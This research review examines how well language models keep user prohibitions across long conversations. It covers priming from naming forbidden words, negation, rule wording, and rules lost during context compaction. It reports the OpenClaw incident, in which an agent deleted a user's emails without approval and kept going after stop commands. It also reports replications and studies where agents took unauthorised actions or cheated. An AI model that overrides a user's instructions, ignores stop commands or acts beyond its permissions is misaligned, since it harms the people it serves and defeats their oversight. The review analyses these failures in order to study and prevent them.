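Replacing a single reply can improve the final result. The researchers took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when given the full task, and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the final result. The harmful reply wasn't usually the latest one, and its distance from the final request made almost no difference. Some of the improvements may be due to chance, since each conversation had several replies to replace. When the researchers repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result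 in all three runs.

A user will probably have trouble guessing which reply to delete, because the problem may have started before the reply that broke the prohibition. In DriftBench, for example, Flash-Lite copied a wrong number from its own earlier checklist. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) proposes a system that makes this choice by weighing the effort of checking an earlier interpretation against the risk of keeping or removing it.

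Deleting replies can also remove useful reminders. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compared conversations that included GPT-5.5's replies with the same conversations after the content of those replies was removed. In one group of tests, models kept inconspicuous rules better with the good replies present, apparently because the replies restated the rules. In another, models usually did better without their own earlier replies, which contained outdated information. If the meal planner deletes a curry recipe that begins "Here is a nut-free version", she also deletes a reminder of her rule.

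Another possibility is to replace the faulty answer with a correct one. *OmniAssistBench* (2026) did this for every earlier answer in tasks with images and sound. Scores improved, though not always noticeably, and the models quickly adopted the shorter format of the correct answers. Such imitation could be what the user wants for a formatting rule. It might help less with a ban on nuts, because a nut-free korma recipe earlier in the conversation would not give the model a satay recipe to copy.

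### Breaking the same prohibition twice

No published experiment appears to test whether, after a user corrects a model for breaking a prohibition, the model breaks it again many turns later. Zhu and Yuan's experiment with reinstatement prompts comes closest, but it measures only immediate recovery.

Continuing the conversations in which the model recovered would be a start, but it could not show whether the first violation made a second more likely. The model may break the rule again just because the rule is hard to follow, as in EvolIF.

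Researchers could avoid this problem by planting the violation themselves. They could insert the same korma with cashews into half of a set of otherwise identical conversations, and a nut-free korma into the other half. The user would then restate the rule in both halves, ask about other things for ten turns and request a satay recipe. If the model included peanuts more often in the first half, that would mean the mistake still influenced it after the correction. In a third group, the researchers could delete the faulty recipe before the user restates the rule, to test whether removing it helps.

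## Why naming the forbidden thing can bring it out

A user who restates a prohibition usually has to mention the forbidden thing again. For example, "Remember, nothing with nuts" puts the word "nuts" in front of the model just before it writes the recipe. Some researchers suspect that this can make a model more likely to produce what it should avoid. Varshney and Yadav suggested this kind of priming as an explanation after a list of withdrawn rules led their model to follow those rules more often.

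Most of the direct evidence comes from small models that had to produce a single word. In the most detailed experiment, a ban usually made the forbidden word less likely but sometimes made it more likely. Models often follow a rule better when it is worded positively, but that doesn't seem to be mainly because positive wording avoids naming the forbidden thing.

### "Do not use the word Paris"

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France and bans the word "Paris". Before writing anything, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It might give "Paris" a probability of 90% without the ban and 50% with it. That would be a large effect, but the model would still break the ban in about half of its answers.

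*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured such probabilities in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer. The prompts included idioms, facts, everyday knowledge such as what a hammer drives in, and surreal sentences. The model received each prompt with and without a sentence that banned the obvious answer by name. Rana then had the model answer each prompt containing the ban 16 times, for 40,000 answers in all. The table shows results from the January version of the paper.

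| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 1,193 | 9.1% |
| 20–40% | 162 | 20.1% |
| 40–60% | 103 | 20.4% |
| 60–80% | 126 | 20.8% |
| 80% or more | 916 | 46.3% |

A corrected version gives a range of 5% to 44%. In both versions, the model broke the ban most often when the forbidden word was the answer it would have given without the ban.

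In the January version, Rana fitted a curve to these results, where P₀ is the word's probability without the ban:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.40-2.27P_0}}$$

The table looks more like three steps than the remarkably tight relationship Rana describes. The rate hardly changes between 20% and 80%, and only 391 of the 2,500 prompts fall in that range.

At P₀ = 0, the edge of the fitted curve, the estimated violation rate is 8%. This rate was not measured, but if it is accurate, the model sometimes says a word only because the prompt told it not to.

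The prompts also require a one-word answer, which often leaves the model no good way to obey the ban. In a longer answer it could call Paris "the city on the Seine", but no other single word correctly completes "The capital of France is". The two instructions conflict, as in the request for marzipan under a nut ban. In some of the failures, the model may therefore have put the question ahead of the ban rather than failed to suppress a word.

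### The ban works, but often too weakly

Rana compared the prompts where the model obeyed the ban with those where it broke it. In the January version, these were the word's average probabilities just before the model answered:

| Outcome | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Model avoided the word | 30% | 8% |
| Model used the word | 71% | 66% |

The ban lowered the probability even in the failures, by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 22 points in the successes. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which negation changed the models' internal calculations in the right direction but often didn't change the answer.

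The difference between 22 and 5 points comes partly from sorting the prompts by outcome. The model is more likely to use a word that still has a high probability after the ban, so many of the cases where the ban had little effect end up among the failures. The two groups also contain different prompts, and the banned words in the failures were much more likely even before the ban.

### How many failures come from the mention?

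The January version attributes 87.5% of 504 failures to priming. It counts a failure as priming if the ban raised the word's probability, or if the model gave more attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "do not".

The attention criterion hardly separates failures from successes. On prompts where the forbidden word was very likely without the ban, it received 20.5% of the attention within the instruction in failures and 20.0% in successes, while "do not" received about 14% in both. By this criterion, an average success would also count as priming.

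In the corrected version, the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. This suggests that naming the word does backfire in some cases, but in most failures the ban didn't make the word more likely. The 27% may overestimate priming, because adding any sentence to a prompt can shift probabilities a little.

A ban that doesn't name the word would be a better control. Rana suggests "Do not mention any cities" or a rhyming clue to the forbidden word, but tested neither. Such wording may not keep the idea out of the model. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that forbidden concepts often remained detectable inside models that avoided them, even when the prompt never named the concept.

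### Looking inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing its results to the next. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

Rana estimated how likely the forbidden word would be if the model had to answer after each layer. The probability stayed close to zero until about layer 20 and then rose quickly. In the last layer, attention lowered the word's probability more in failures (13 points) than in successes (5 points), but the feed-forward part more than offset this, raising it by 39 points in failures and 10 in successes.

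To test which layers matter, Rana used activation patching. Rana ran the model on a prompt with the ban and one without it, copied the numbers from one layer of the run without the ban into the same layer of the run with it, and checked whether the answer changed. At every layer up to 22, this made the forbidden word less likely. At layer 23 it had almost no effect, and from layer 24 to 27 it made the word 3 to 7 points more likely.

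Rana concludes that the late layers override the ban, but the patching doesn't quite show this. If the word becomes more likely when a layer's numbers are replaced with those from a run without the ban, then the original numbers were helping to suppress the word. This places some of the ban's effect in the late layers, but it doesn't show that those layers caused the failures.

The seven-point gain is also surprisingly small. After layer 27, the model only has to turn the result into token probabilities, so copying that layer's full output should return the word's probability to its level without the ban, which was at least 80% for these prompts. With the ban, the model used the forbidden words in fewer than half of its answers, so one would expect a much larger gain. All these layer figures come from the January version.

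### White bears and filler text

In a classic psychology demonstration, people told not to think of a white bear find it hard to think of anything else. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar "rebound" in nine open models, from the very small GPT-2 to GPT-OSS-20B. Its dataset, ReboundBench, has about 5,000 prompts. Each names a topic, tells the model not to mention a particular word and continues with up to 1,024 tokens of filler. The researchers then measured the probability of the forbidden word.

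The filler was related, neutral or repetitive. If the forbidden word was "sheep" in a text about farm animals, related filler might discuss cows and pigs. Neutral filler was grammatical but had little content. Repetitive filler restated the topic without using the forbidden word.

Mann and colleagues measured rebound in bits, where one bit means that the word is twice as likely:

$$\text{rebound} = \log_2 p(\text{word}) - \text{average of } \log_2 p(\text{word}) \text{ after the longest filler}$$

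For example, if a word has a probability of 0.1% after the longest filler and 0.8% after a short one, the rebound is three bits. The word is eight times as likely after the short filler, but the model would still almost never produce it.

Mann and colleagues report that related text causes the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest. A later version of *Don't Think of the White Bear*, also covering nine models, repeats this conclusion. But the pattern doesn't hold in every model. Total rebound across all filler lengths was highest with related text in five of the nine models and lowest with repetition in six. In Bloom-560M, repetition produced the most rebound.

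The comparison with the longest filler is a serious weakness because a word that has just appeared in a prompt is often more likely to appear again, whether or not the prompt forbids it. To show that the ban caused the rebound, one would have to compare the ban with a neutral mention of sheep. The researchers did run prompts without the ban, but their main rebound results don't use them.

The abstract of the 2025 version also states that rebound intensifies with longer filler, but the detailed results mostly show the opposite. Rebound fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of filler lengths in every combination of model and filler except GPT-OSS-20B with repetition, which had no rebound to begin with. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that an early mention of nuts would still prime the model thirty turns later.

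Mann and colleagues also switched off the attention heads of one model, Llama 3 8B, one at a time. A head is a unit within the attention part of a layer, and this model has more than 1,000. About 27% of the heads made the forbidden word more likely and 30% made it less likely. 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Early layers mostly suppressed the word, while the heads that promoted it most strongly were in layers 12 to 17 of 32.

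This differs from Rana's account, in which the feed-forward parts of the last few layers pushed the model most strongly towards the word. Both could be right, because the two studies used different models and Mann and colleagues tested only attention heads. But the difference means there is no established mechanism that a developer could switch off.

### What this means for reminders

Even if repetition does help suppression, this result doesn't show that repeating a rule such as "no nuts" would help, because the repetitive filler restates the topic without repeating the ban. In one example, the prompt bans any mention of the Eiffel Tower and then continues with remarks about Paris and its tourists.

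This raises the question of whether a reminder should name the forbidden thing. "Remember, nothing with nuts" restates the ban and mentions nuts. "Remember the food rule from my first message" doesn't mention them, but the model has to find the rule. Both kinds of reminder have helped. PrefEval's reminder didn't repeat the preference, and Zhu and Yuan's reinstatement prompts restated the rule.

These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which kind of reminder works better. They do suggest that the benefit of restating a rule usually outweighs any priming it causes. Testing both kinds of reminder in copies of the same conversation would show which works better, ideally with a third copy that mentions nuts without any rule.

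### Models mishandle "not" without a forbidden word

Some failures look like priming but have another cause. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37 to 71% of cases, the models repeated the answer to the same question without "not". The question never mentions Madrid, so a model that answers "Madrid" can't be copying the word from the prompt.

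*When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models on 14 ethical dilemmas. In one, a repairman could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The models had to agree or disagree with statements such as "They should rob the store" and "They should not rob the store". Disagreement with the second statement counted as support for robbery. By this measure, the open models supported the disputed actions 24% of the time for statements with "should" and 77% for statements with "should not".

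The models may have tended to disagree with a statement whatever it was. They supported an action 24% of the time when the statement used "should", which means they disagreed 76% of the time, and they disagreed with the "should not" version 77% of the time. These figures therefore don't show that the models treated a prohibition as permission.

The open models did seem to overlook the word "not", but all four were very small, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The American commercial models were more consistent, at 25% and 34%, and Gemini 3 Flash showed no inconsistency. In a related audit of 23 models, *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) found that reasoning before answering helped only in some cases. In both studies, the models judged someone else's decision and were not themselves forbidden to do anything.

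### The same rule, worded positively

Common advice is to tell a model what to do instead of what to avoid. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", but unlike two other studies, it didn't test rewording directly.

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked for answers of an exact length and changed only the wording of the rule. They used 100 tasks with target lengths of 5 to 12 words. The table shows how often 11 models met the target, with eight words as the example.

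| Wording | Correct length |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words." | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly eight words." | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words." | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than eight words." | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than eight words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than eight." | 28.9% |

Negation can't be the whole explanation, because "Do not fail to" worked as well as the positive version. In a follow-up with nine models, the plain positive rule succeeded 54.9% of the time and the worst "avoid" version 33.8%. A positive sentence with the number at the end, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight", succeeded only 36.7% of the time, so most of the gap can appear without negative wording.

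Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested a rule closer to everyday use. They told coding agents, which are models that edit software and run commands, to put the comment "# @tracked" in every Python function they added or changed. The researchers added this one instruction to the file of project rules that an agent reads at the start of a session. Each agent worked on each of 86 tasks three times with each wording of the rule. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which every function had the comment.

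| Model | "Add…" | "Add… because…" | "If you… add…" | "Never… without…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Sonnet's score fell 54 points with the "never" version. Opus's fell only seven, which could be due to chance. This difference between two models from the same company is a good reason to test a rule's wording on the model that will use it.

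Priming can't explain Sonnet's result. The rule names the comment the model is supposed to write, so priming would have helped the model comply. The awkward double negative in "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment" is a more likely cause. Each style had only one text, so the result may reflect this sentence more than negative wording in general.

Both studies reword a requirement, and neither compares an ordinary ban, such as "no nuts", with a positive equivalent. Such an equivalent is hard to write. "Thicken the sauce with coconut milk" doesn't exclude toasted almonds on top. A complete positive version would have to list every permitted ingredient, which would rule out many foods the user never meant to forbid. Adding the alternative to the ban, as in "no nuts; thicken the sauce with coconut milk", avoids this problem, though none of these studies tested it.

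### From one word to a conversation

Even though bans on particular words name the forbidden words, they often work well in ordinary answers, as they did in both EvolIF and Mittal's experiment. Many of those answers might have avoided the words without the ban, but both results are evidence against the idea that naming a word usually makes a model use it.

Rana's finding about likely words seems more useful for conversations than the idea of priming. Cashews are a common ingredient in a korma, so a nut ban is harder to keep there than in a tomato soup. The same reasoning fits the bullet points in Gamage's experiment and the study of compact constraints in code generation. In that study, models followed at least 99% of the rules that matched their usual way of writing code, and compliance was 9.3 points lower for rules that went against it.

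A probability measured at one point in an answer doesn't show whether the whole answer will obey the rule. Suppose a forbidden word has only a 0.1% chance of appearing at each of 500 positions, independently of the others. The chance that it appears at least once is:

$$1-0.999^{500}\approx 0.39$$

A real model's probabilities change from one token to the next, but the example shows why a ban can hold almost every time in a one-word test and still fail often in a long recipe.

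Many prohibitions also concern what a model does, and the probability of a word is weak evidence of whether the model will obey them. Suppose a user tells a travel assistant, "Don't book anything without asking me first." The assistant can use the word "book" and still obey, as in "Shall I book the 9:40 train?", or break the rule by buying the ticket without writing anything to the user.

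## When the rule drops out of the context: the OpenClaw inbox incident

In the experiments described so far, the rule was usually still in the text the model received. But in a long session, the program that runs the model may remove it. In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted or archived more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, even though she had told it not to act without her approval. She believes her instruction disappeared when the program compacted the conversation.

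Four studies published between June and October 2026 make this plausible. Summaries often left out prohibitions, and models then did things they had avoided while the rule was visible. It is less certain that this happened to Yue, because the agent later claimed to remember her instruction.

### How a summary loses a rule

Agent programs usually compact a conversation when it fills 90 to 95% of the context window, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. It typically works like this:

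1. The program asks the model to summarise its work so far.
2. It discards the old turns.
3. It starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

Here is an invented example with the meal planner:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Turn 1 | The user asks for a week of dinners and adds, "Suggest nothing with nuts, but coconut is fine." |
| Turns 2–30 | She accepts a dal for Monday and a soup for Tuesday, rejects two fish dishes and pastes in a long price list. |
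| Summary | "Planning a week of dinners. Monday: dal. Tuesday: tomato soup. User dislikes fish. Next: a curry for Wednesday." |
| Turn 31 | She asks for the curry, and the model suggests a korma with cashews. |

Everything in the summary is true, and the model can continue planning without detecting that anything is missing. A summary could also keep "no nuts" but omit the exception for coconut.

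With a sliding window, the program instead deletes the oldest turns and keeps the latest ones word for word, so it would lose the nut rule from turn 1 but keep a rule from turn 28. A full reset discards the whole conversation, including the task, unless the program reloads it from somewhere else. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes an entry dated 17 October 2026 in OpenAI's misalignment reports about an agent that turned to an unrelated malicious email task after a reset. The agent reportedly wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an email but never ran them.

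### Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's computer. Yue described the incident in posts on X, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog on 23 February (Willison, 2026). She had asked the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). She then connected it to her much larger main inbox.

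Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete emails in bulk. A comment in one command describes a "nuclear option" of trashing every email older than 15 February that wasn't on the agent's keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it carried on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, where she shut down its processes.

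Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, presents this as her belief. The unofficial site CoClaw notes that OpenClaw's documentation does not show how she had set up the agent or that compaction caused the loss.

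### The agent's claim to remember

Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, and it said yes, according to *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an employee of Kore.ai, which sells AI agents to businesses. If the agent had remembered the instruction all along, this would be a case of knows-but-violates, and compaction would not be the cause.

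But the "yes" is much weaker evidence than a recall probe. Yue asked after the deletions, when the conversation already included her messages telling the agent to stop. If her question repeated the instruction, the model only had to agree with it. The agent may also have found the instruction in a saved file. 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that the agent edited its own MEMORY.md, whose contents survive compaction, and suggests that a vague version of the order had remained in the summary.

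Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the stop messages, which were the newest in the conversation. The model may have received them and carried on, or the program may have held them back until the model finished its series of commands.

Logs could answer most of these questions. The most important record is the complete text the model received just before the first deletion, including any summary and memory files. If Yue's instruction was there, the model broke a rule it could read. If it wasn't, these records would help to show why:

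- **The time of the compaction.** If the first deletion came earlier, Yue's explanation is wrong.
- **The conversation before compaction and the summary.** Comparing them would show whether the summary dropped her instruction or changed its meaning.
- **The delivery time of each stop message.** This would show whether the model had received it before issuing further commands.
- **The text the model received with her question about remembering.** This would show whether it had a fresh copy of the instruction to agree with.

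### Repeating the incident

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails. Like Yue, the user asked the agent to suggest deletions and wait for approval. The program compacted the conversation once it exceeded 100,000 tokens. The user then told the agent to continue, but did not approve any deletions.

The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but afterwards it deleted at least one email in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary included the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%). In the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 28 (37%). The sessions are not fully independent, because the researchers made 20 summaries and continued from each one with five different phrases, such as "Keep going".

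In Wang and colleagues' example session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. This change may matter as much as the missing prohibition, because an agent still instructed to suggest deletions might be less likely to delete anything, even without the prohibition.

The experiment shows that Yue's explanation could be right. But losing the instruction doesn't make deletions inevitable, at least with this model, since the agent deleted nothing in most of the sessions where the instruction was missing.

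### How often summaries drop prohibitions

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted one of 15 rules, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", into the first message of conversations of about 100,000 tokens. On average, 17% of the rules survived compaction. That average includes two methods, one of them a sliding window of five turns, that don't write a summary and kept almost none of the rules.

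The results also depended heavily on the conversation. GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers tested on longer conversations, kept between 6.7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the data and the summary prompt. Retention was lowest in the everyday chats. Each was a chain of about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could easily have treated a rule from the first one as expired, even though the rule began with "For the rest of this session". The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

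Salle and colleagues found much smaller losses in 44 real coding sessions. They used one language model to extract 269 user constraints and another to check whether the next summary contained them. The summaries kept 81%, but the losses varied by type:

| What the constraint was about | Dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

The last figure may be based on very few cases, since 7 out of 19 would give that percentage. Salle and colleagues call this group "scope exclusions", but it consists of prohibitions, not exceptions to prohibitions. None of the four studies reports how often summaries keep a prohibition but omit its exception.

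Instructions about how to work disappeared almost as often as prohibitions, so whether an instruction forbids or requires something doesn't explain the losses. Salle and colleagues suspect that models write down what they need to continue the task, and a model can continue without knowing what it mustn't touch. A description of the product is also easier to recover, because the agent can reread the files it has written.

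The losses can grow when a model summarises its own earlier summaries. In another test by Salle and colleagues, agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules, which banned copying the original, using the internet and submitting work derived from the original. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, although the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Some models summarised more often than others, so the later averages may come mostly from models that drop more rules, which would exaggerate the growth.

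These losses can't explain why some agents in that test cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

### What models do without the rule

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how losing a rule affects models' behaviour. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. With the whole conversation in the context, they never broke the rule. After compaction, they took the forbidden action in 30% of trials, compared with 47% when they had never received the rule.

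A check covering five of the models found no violations in the 90 trials where the summary kept the rule, and violations in 38% of the 315 trials where it didn't. Some of these trials included text designed to crowd the rule out of the summary or get it deleted, so the rule was lost more often than it would be in ordinary use.

The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek's violation rate fell from 93% to 13% when it used GLM's summary instead of its own. Each combination had only 15 trials, but the differences are large.

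When Chen cut the maximum length of the summary from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Keeping only the most recent turns led to a higher violation rate (38%) than an ordinary summary (26%), while a method that also kept the oldest turn led to no violations. Most of these summaries were much shorter than a long working session would need, so the rates probably don't apply to such sessions.

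*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately removed the rules from the summary of a conversation. Five models then took unauthorised actions, such as changing a live system without approval, in 87% of trials. They took none when the summary kept the rules, so shortening the conversation did not cause these actions by itself. The 87% comes from four tasks chosen because they had already produced many violations, and it doesn't show how often real summaries omit such rules.

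### Reloading the rules

If a rule disappears in compaction, the program can restore it from a copy kept outside the conversation. When Chen's program restored the original rule after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens, violations fell to zero in the main tests. With the rule restored, three of the models still completed 99% of similar requests that it allowed, such as emailing a colleague.

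A rule in the system prompt may not need this treatment, because many programs leave the system prompt untouched during compaction. In another of Chen's tests, compaction didn't increase the violation rate for rules in the system prompt, but it raised the rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user. A nut rule that a meal-kit company put in the system prompt would therefore be less likely to be broken after compaction than one the meal planner gave in the conversation.

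Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message and add any standing rule to a separate list. The list captured more than 90% of the inserted rules. With the summary alone, compliance was about 54%, which is close to guessing because the test offered two possible answers. Adding the list to the summary raised compliance to between 93 and 96%.

As described in the paper, this procedure adds rules but never deletes them. If the meal planner said nuts were fine again, the list would still contain the old ban. Zhu and Yuan found that outdated lists can cause relapse.

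Reloading a rule can't help when the rule is already in the model's context and the model ignores it, as in DriftBench. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to wait in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of those sessions, it asked for confirmation and called the delete command at the same time. In tests by Ying and colleagues, models took unauthorised actions in 9.33% of the trials where the rules were fully visible and such an action was possible, but in none of 250 trials on ten other tasks.

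Reloading might therefore have saved Yue's emails if compaction had removed her instruction, but it would have made little difference if the agent still had it. The alternative is to enforce permissions in software, for example by having the mail system block every deletion that Yue hasn't approved, whatever the agent's summary contains.

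## How persistence is measured and why published rates differ

Published rates for how often models keep a rule range from under 10% to 100%, partly because the models and rules differ and partly because researchers count different things. In the revised DriftBench paper, *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) counts it as a failure when a proposal only stretches a constraint. Zhu and Yuan fail an answer that keeps the rule but does the task badly, while Gamage checks only whether the rules were kept.

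| Study | Kind of rule | Greatest depth | Text between rule and test | Checked by | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamage | Eight formatting rules | Turn 25 | Steps in a debugging task | Program | Breaking the rule in the closing summary |
| Canaverde and colleagues, SEQUOR | Form and style | Turn 50 | Everyday questions, all scored | Model judge | Breaking any rule in force |
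| PrefEval | Preferences, mostly things to avoid | 300 turns | Unrelated real conversations | Model judge | Ignoring the preference or not helping |
| Kruthof, DriftBench | Limits on a research plan | Turn 6, or 8 with checkpoints | "Continue." or requests for improvement | Model judge | Stretching or breaking any constraint |
| Zhu and Yuan, StateTrack-Bench | One rule of five kinds | Turn 12, or 50 in small trials | Related questions that avoid the rule's words | Mainly a model judge | Breaking the rule or not doing the task |
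| Varshney and Yadav, StateWise | Formatting rules that change | Turn 8 | Rule changes, tasks and distractions | Program | Breaking an active rule or satisfying a withdrawn one |
| Zhu, ReBIND | Extra functions in a program | 8 turns after the cancellation | User messages without replies | Program | Including the cancelled function |

### Rates per answer and per conversation

Suppose a model obeys a prohibition in 97% of its answers, and an error in one answer doesn't make an error in another more likely. The share of 25-turn conversations without any violation is then:

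$$0.97^{25} \approx 0.47$$

For the same model, a researcher could report that 97% of replies follow the rule or that 47% of conversations contain no violations. The per-reply figure is probably more useful for a rule about bullet points, because each violation is a small nuisance. The per-conversation figure matters more when the rule is about a nut allergy or deleting emails, because a single violation could do serious harm.

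The share of conversations without violations depends on how the violations cluster, as well as on the per-turn compliance rate. In 100 conversations of 25 turns, a 97% per-turn rate means 75 violations. If each is in a different conversation, 25 conversations have no violations, but if they fill every turn of three conversations, 97 have none.

Varshney and Yadav report both kinds of rate. Their untrained Llama model satisfied 79% of the active rules, and 27.5% of its conversations contained no error. The conversations averaged six turns. If errors were independent, about 25% of conversations would have had no broken rules with one active rule per turn, and about 6% with two. Many turns had two or three active rules, and a conversation also had to be free of relapses to count as error-free. The errors must therefore have been concentrated in some conversations, perhaps those with the hardest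 rules.

The published rate also depends on whether a study counts the rules obeyed in each answer or the answers that obey every rule. At turn 25, without the added tools, Mistral Large 3 obeyed an average of 82% of Gamage's eight rules, but 83% of its answers broke at least one.

### Rules that the model never adopted

A model can't lose a rule that it never followed. Suppose researchers check 100 conversations twice, with these invented results:

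| | Obeys at turn 20 | Breaks the rule at turn 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys at first | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Breaks the rule at first | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The model obeys the prohibition in 60 of 100 conversations at first and in 45 at turn 20, so compliance falls 15 points to 45%. Retention is the share of initially compliant conversations in which the model still obeys, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. The net fall in compliance is 15 points because the model stopped obeying in 20 conversations and started obeying in five others.

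Retention can be below 100% even if the rule never fades. If a model had a 60% chance of obeying in each answer, independently of the others, its retention would be 60% at both turn 2 and turn 50. Researchers should therefore compare retention over 20 turns with retention over one.

Calculating retention also requires checking the same conversation more than once. Canaverde and colleagues follow each conversation through all 50 turns but publish only the averages at each turn. Gamage uses separate conversations for each depth, but the program checked every answer from turn 3 onwards and stored the results, so the logs could show when the model first broke a rule in each conversation. The early answers would be an imperfect baseline because most of them respond to a request to continue the investigation, not to the demanding request for a full summary.

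A model may obey a prohibition at turn 1, break it at turn 12, and obey it again at turn 20. For this reason, Zhu reports how many programs show a relapse at a given depth instead of the time until the first relapse.

### What the model would have done anyway

Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain bullet points when nobody has banned them. With a ban, 90% of its answers comply. That sounds like a high rate, but the ban removed only half of the violations:

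$$1-\frac{\text{violation rate with the ban}}{\text{violation rate without the ban}} = 1-\frac{0.10}{0.20} = 0.5$$

If only 10% of its answers had contained bullet points without the ban, 90% compliance would mean that the ban had no effect.

Varshney and Yadav correct their relapse rate for chance, but not their persistence rate. SEQUOR's filter allows rules that up to 30% of answers satisfy even when the rule isn't given, so a model no longer affected by such a rule could still score 30%.

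Researchers should also measure how often the model does the prohibited thing without the rule, using the same request at the same point in the conversation, since a model might use more bullet points at turn 25 than at turn 1 even if no rule forbids them. Zhu measures a rule's effect by running the same prompt twice, once with the rule and once with neutral text of the same length in its place. Simply deleting the rule is not equivalent. In a small comparison on ten rules, the two methods agreed on only six, which is no better than chance.

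### Turns, tokens and earlier replies

In Gamage's experiment, turn 5 comes after about 2,600 tokens without the added tool descriptions and about 12,600 with them. A result given only in turns doesn't show this difference, which is one reason not to apply a figure such as Safe Turn Depth to another product.

The tool descriptions are also present from the beginning in the turn-5 test, but only for the last nine turns in the later tests. In every test from turn 13 onwards, the model reads the policy file before the descriptions appear. The turn-5 and turn-25 tests in this condition therefore differ in the order of events as well as in depth.

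The filler can also prompt the model to apply the rule, as it did in the DeepSeek V4 Pro replication. To prevent this, Zhu and Yuan wrote follow-up questions that shared less than 5% of their vocabulary with the rule. But a question can be related to the rule without repeating its words. A question about almond flour shares no words with "nothing with nuts" but might still prompt the model to apply that rule.

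Zhu and Yuan also made the later questions more complex, to put more pressure on the rule. If compliance had fallen steeply by turn 12, it would have been hard to tell whether distance from the rule or harder questions caused the drop. Most of their models stayed stable even as the questions got harder, which makes the result somewhat more reassuring.

The conversation also includes the model's own replies. In Gamage's experiment and in SEQUOR, an early violation stays in the history, where the model can copy it. That can't happen in PrefEval or ReBIND. Leaving violations in gives a better estimate of what users experience, while replacing them with compliant answers better measures how well the original rule works by itself.

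### The closing request and the length of the answer

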